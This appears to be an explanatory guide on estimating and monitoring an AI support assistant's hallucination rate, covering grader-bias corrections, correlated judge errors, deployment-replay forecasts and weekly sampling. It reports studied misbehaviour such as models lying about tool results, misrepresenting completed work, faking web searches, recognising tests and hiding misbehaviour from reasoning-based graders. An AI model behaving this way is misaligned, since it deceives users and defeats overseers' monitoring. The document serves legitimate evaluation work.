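Suppose the grader flags 9.2% of 20,000 responses. In a separate sample of 1,000, the grader flags 92 responses and people find hallucinations in 56, so the grader overstates the rate by 3.6 percentage points. Subtracting that from 9.2% gives an estimate of 5.6%. This method requires no assumptions about how the grader errs, but both samples have to come from the same traffic.

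A refined version adds a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on the small sample + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the small sample)

If the grader flags fewer responses in the small sample than in the large one, the small sample was probably easier than usual, so the method raises the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased grader. The best λ in this example is about 0.45.

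| Method | 95% interval around 5.6% |
|---|---|
| People's 1,000 labels alone | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±1.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±1.2 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. The best one is as precise as about 1,500 human labels, so the 20,000 machine labels saved the team about 500 human ones. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would save about 3,100.

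This happens outside the example too. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for its corrected estimate to improve on one from human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

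### When the corrections fail

The Rogan-Gladen formula is very sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity. Suppose the team measures a specificity of 95% on easy cases, but the grader passes only 90% of sound responses in real traffic. The grader then flags 13.9% of responses, and the formula corrects this to 11.9%, twice the true rate. If the specificity in real traffic is instead 99%, the corrected rate is 0.6%.

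The grader's sensitivity can change too. On RAGTruth, the Decider caught 96% of responses with three or more marked errors, but only 57% of those with one. If a new version of the assistant makes fewer errors per faulty response, the grader may miss a larger share of those responses, making the improvement look bigger than it is.

The two methods give different estimates when people label an unrepresentative set. Suppose the team uses its older test set, which has too many out-of-scope questions and a true rate of 10.1%. If the grader is as accurate on this set as on the traffic, the Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 5.6%. Prediction-powered inference gives 6.7% in its basic form and 8.6% with λ at 0.45, because it assumes that the labelled responses resemble the traffic.

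But a grader is unlikely to be equally accurate on password resets and out-of-scope questions. The team should either have people label a random sample of traffic, or measure the grader's accuracy separately for each class of question and weight each class's corrected rate by its share of traffic.

Using an automated grader to compare two models is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw results from Mistral Large as the grader put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with a single set of figures for the grader's accuracy put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

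The correction made the result worse because the grader was much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses. This value was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. Prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, gave the correct direction but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points.

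Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and state how many human labels they used. If the denominator is small or differs between models, they should weaken their conclusions instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

### Shared blind spots

A grader that relies on its memory may make the same error as the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same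 company.

Suppose the support assistant's grader has its usual 80% sensitivity for one candidate model but only 60% for a second, made by the grader's developer. Both models hallucinate 5.6% of the time. If the team assumes 80% sensitivity for both, it will calculate corrected rates of 5.6% for the first and 4.1% for the second, and wrongly conclude that the second hallucinates less.

Graders may also prefer the style of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own families. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), graders from four families of older open models chose the better of two answers. Each grader chose its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than the other graders did. Both studies measured general quality or preference, so they don't show how much this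 favouritism affects a hallucination rate.

A second grader helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared graders on essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. On the verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, three language models from other companies gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but that were missing from the graders' instructions.

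The graders' errors overlapped less when they checked responses against documents. In Liu and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and the Decider were both wrong on 4% of responses, not far above the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. One grader's errors are mostly false alarms and the other's are mostly missed hallucinations, so their disagreements are useful for choosing which responses a human should review.

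Agreement between graders is less informative than disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect. Confidence scores don't solve this, since GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its errors. The team therefore needs people to check some responses that every grader passed with high confidence.

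The human checkers need evidence beyond the retrieved pages. Under the earlier assumptions, searches that return the wrong manual account for about 1.0 percentage point of the assistant's 5.6% rate. If the checkers see only the retrieved pages, they will approve the same false answers as the grader, and even a perfect correction will give 4.6%.

### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations. On some batches, the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict when they worked independently, though agreement rose considerably after discussion.

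The researchers added two categories for borderline cases. "Benign" hallucinations are not in the source but are true or otherwise acceptable to a reader, and "questionable" ones are those reasonable people might disagree about. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one hallucination under three definitions of the term.

| Model | Clear and unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
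|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

These rates are high because the summaries were hard cases. Counting benign additions as hallucinations raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate by more than 20 points and moved it from fifth to seventh place among the ten models.

The support assistant's team will face the same question when the assistant advises a customer to unplug a heater before cleaning it, which the manual doesn't mention. The team should settle such cases in written instructions before labelling starts, and have two people label some of the same responses independently. If they still disagree on 3% of responses, a reported change from 5.6% to 5.0% may depend on who did the labelling.

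## Can the rate be forecast before launch and followed afterwards?

A hallucination rate measured on last month's traffic, even after careful correction, applies only to the version of the assistant that answered those queries. Before launching a new model, the team can have it answer the same queries and use the measured rate as a forecast. After launch, the team can check the forecast against live traffic and keep measuring.

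### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation. They tested it on several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
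2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.
5. Freeze the resulting rates as the forecast, along with the grader's instructions.
6. After release, grade a random sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and compare.

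The replayed messages have the same mix as recent traffic, so the results need no reweighting. They also look real to the model, which matters because models may behave differently when they detect a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of every conventional test set.

Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new model's answers. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

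### What the 20 categories measure

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and most have little to do with hallucination. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to users, such as harassment and emotional dependence. The other nine include asking for needless confirmation and claiming to work in the background.

None of the categories covers ordinary factual mistakes. The closest, "fabricated facts", leaves out a wrong warranty period if the model's reasoning shows no sign of doubt. "Lying about tools" covers invented or misreported tool results, such as a made-up delivery date after a failed database lookup.

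A team could use the same procedure with a hallucination grader. But the published results don't show how accurate such a forecast would be.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Replay's best result was predicting whether rates would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where a harmful-content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). Difficult prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, predicted it correctly in seven (54%).

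The gap between replay and the difficult prompts is smaller than it looks, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from either model. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. None of the 13 cases involved fabrication.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 in six categories that involve false or misleading statements, in cases per 100,000 replies.

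| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

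Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But its forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the real rate. Its largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browsing tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web.

Overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The score for each category was

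−[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and k the observed one. Lower is better, and the score is lowest when p equals k. Errors in common categories tend to cost more, so the forecast for fabricated facts lost more ground to the simple assumption than the one for calculator hacking did. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better total.

Williams and colleagues emphasize that replay was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, assuming no change is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

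Corrections also affected the comparison. OpenAI registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple assumption look worse until the researchers corrected the mistake. They also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the study had looked at the outcomes.

### Why a replay differs from real use

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Because the model and queries matched production, any systematic difference in the rates came from the replay environment. They compared this replay with a replay of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic to isolate the effect of new queries.

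The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a problem they have since fixed, in which their software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a database may return something different on the day of the replay.

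The query mix may still matter. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product a few months apart, so their queries were much more alike than those of a demonstration and a public launch.

The support assistant could have the same problem. Suppose 10% of its queries need the order database, which is unavailable during the replay, and the assistant invents an answer to half of them. If it hallucinates on 5.6% of the other queries, the replay will forecast a rate of about 10%, although nothing is wrong with the new model.

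The team can detect such problems by replaying the current model too. For example, the current model's replay might give 7.0% when its known production rate is 5.6%. If the new model's replay gives 5.0%, an adjusted forecast is 5.6% × 5.0/7.0 = 4.0%. OpenAI similarly compared replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and predicted that the newer model would make about 30% fewer false reports of completed work.

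The adjustment assumes that the replay distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which may not hold for fabricated facts. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns that the false alarms caused by removing personal details may affect the two models differently. The grader for this category also raises more false alarms than most graders, according to the GPT-5.6 card.

The later cards add little evidence about how accurate the forecasts are. OpenAI changed its software so much after the GPT-5.5 forecast that it could not fairly compare the forecast with the actual results. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and still found a median error of a factor of 1.5.

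Newer models may also be better at recognizing a replay. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using another model to simulate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra's reasoning was also less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. A grader that relies on that reasoning could therefore report fewer fabricated facts even if the model fabricates just as many.

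### Forecasting without logs

A team that has not launched yet has no traffic to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could substitute for that traffic. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

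Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, including fabricated facts, than for the others. One likely reason is that WildChat conversations are simple. About two thirds of the sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

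Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the deception-like categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

WildChat could help the support assistant's team choose between two general-purpose models. It can't forecast the assistant's hallucination rate, because its users weren't asking about the company's heaters and its conversations don't test the search through the manuals. A small pilot would give a better forecast because its queries would be about the right products, but the estimate would be imprecise. With 300 queries and a measured rate of 5.6%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.6 percentage points either way.

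### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate beyond the test sample. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the hundredth try, so the researchers measure how likely each test query is to produce the failure. They then use the riskiest test queries to estimate how risky the worst queries will be in a much larger set.

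Let p be the chance that a query produces the failure. Among the riskiest queries, Jones and colleagues found that −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the support assistant's riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have at least a 1% chance of producing dangerous repair advice, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 5% chance. Then −ln p falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65, and the same factor gives the next values:

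| Riskiest queries | −ln p | Chance of dangerous advice (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1.95 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.82 | 44% |

The actual method fits a line to the ten highest-risk queries instead of using two points. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. These tests concerned instructions for making dangerous substances. The researchers also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power, but did not test fabrication.

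The method assumes that customers will keep sending the same kinds of query, and an unusual set of ten risky queries can make its forecast inaccurate. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute and needs no grader. The support assistant's team would instead have to generate many answers to each query and grade them all. Because the grader's specificity is 95%, even a query that never causes a failure would appear to have a 5% chance of failure, so a person would have to check the flagged answers.

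Other methods sample inputs on which the model is likely to fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses reweighting like that described earlier and reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of tasks. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of extreme behaviour, such as endless output, on artificially generated prompts. They caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in deployment.

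### A random sample every week

After launch, the team should label the same number of randomly chosen responses each week, using the same instructions. Suppose it labels 125 from each of the assistant's four classes. It can then set an alarm for each class at a number of hallucinations that the sample would reach less than 1% of the time if the rate had not changed.

| Class of query | Usual rate | Expected hallucinations in 125 responses | Alarm at |
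|---|---|---|---|
| Common, documented | 1% | 1.3 | 5 |
| Rare, documented | 6% | 7.5 | 15 |
| Out of scope | 25% | 31.3 | 44 |
| Ambiguous or multi-turn | 10% | 12.5 | 22 |

The four alarms together will go off by mistake once or twice a year. If the rate on out-of-scope queries rises from 25% to 40%, the alarm for that class has an 88% chance of going off in the first week. An alarm on the overall rate, which would rise by only 1.8 points, would have about a 42% chance.

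Small changes in a low rate take longer to find. If the rate on common questions triples from 1% to 3%, the alarm has a 32% chance of going off in the first week and a 79% chance of doing so within four weeks. The team can label a larger sample of common questions if it needs a faster warning.

Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring the highest failure probability among recent queries. This maximum could rise before the first dangerous answer appears, though a team would have to generate several answers to each query to measure it.

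### Has the assistant changed, or have the queries?

Rates can change a lot without a new model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour within each ChatGPT deployment. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI also altered ChatGPT's instructions and other settings during those weeks, so new queries don't account for all of the variation.

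When the assistant's overall rate rises, the team can use the split between mix and within-class effects to see how much of the rise comes from a new mix of classes. A rise within a class could still have several causes, and two weekly checks help to tell them apart:

- The live assistant answers the same 200 queries every week. If it starts making more errors on them, the cause is probably the model, its instructions, the search or the manuals, because the queries are the same.
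- The automated grader labels the same 200 old responses every week. If it flags more of them than before, the grader has changed.

If both results are stable but the rate on rare questions has doubled, customers are probably asking harder questions within that class, perhaps about a product that has just gone on sale. The team has to update the expected answers whenever a manual changes, or new answers that are correct will look like errors.

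### Staged release

In a staged release, a random share of customers gets the new version while the others keep the old one. Both groups use the assistant in the same weeks, so a holiday or product launch affects them equally. The team should assign versions by customer rather than by message, because a mistake by one version can carry over into the other's next answer.

In a trial of this kind, OpenAI measured a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Besides fabrication, that rate includes answers that sound more confident than the model's reasoning and false claims to be working in the background, so it is not a hallucination rate. When Williams and colleagues later measured GPT-5.2 in production, they found fabricated facts in 0.27% of replies, about a sixth of the deception rate, although the two measurements may have used different graders.

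A trial can also contradict an earlier test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that the share of safe responses in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the trials may have been too small to detect one. OpenAI released the update and planned to investigate the discrepancy while monitoring live use.

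Detecting a smaller change in the hallucination rate takes a larger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the support assistant's rate, from 5.6% to 11.2%, the team needs about 380 labelled responses from each version. For the same chance of detecting an improvement to 4.2%, it needs about 3,700 from each. The team could therefore start with a few hundred responses from each version to check for a large increase, then give the new version to more customers and keep labelling to find out whether it is better.

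### Why complaints undercount

Customers can report only the errors they notice, and most won't report even those. Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 queries a month and hallucinates in 5,600 of its responses. If customers notice a fifth of these errors and report 5% of the ones they notice, the company receives 56 complaints, one for every 100 errors.

Multiplying complaints by 100 would not give a reliable rate, because the share of hallucinations that customers notice can change. Suppose a new version hallucinates in 7,000 responses, but its false answers are more plausible, so customers notice only a tenth of them. Complaints fall to 35 even though hallucinations have risen by a quarter. A more prominent report button could also raise complaints without any change in the answers.

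Complaints are more useful for finding rare errors with obvious consequences. If one response in 10,000 gives advice that blows a fuse, about ten customers a month will receive it, but a random sample of 2,000 responses has only an 18% chance of including any of that advice. Even one complaint about a blown fuse is a reason to search the logs for similar advice and add the query to the stress set.
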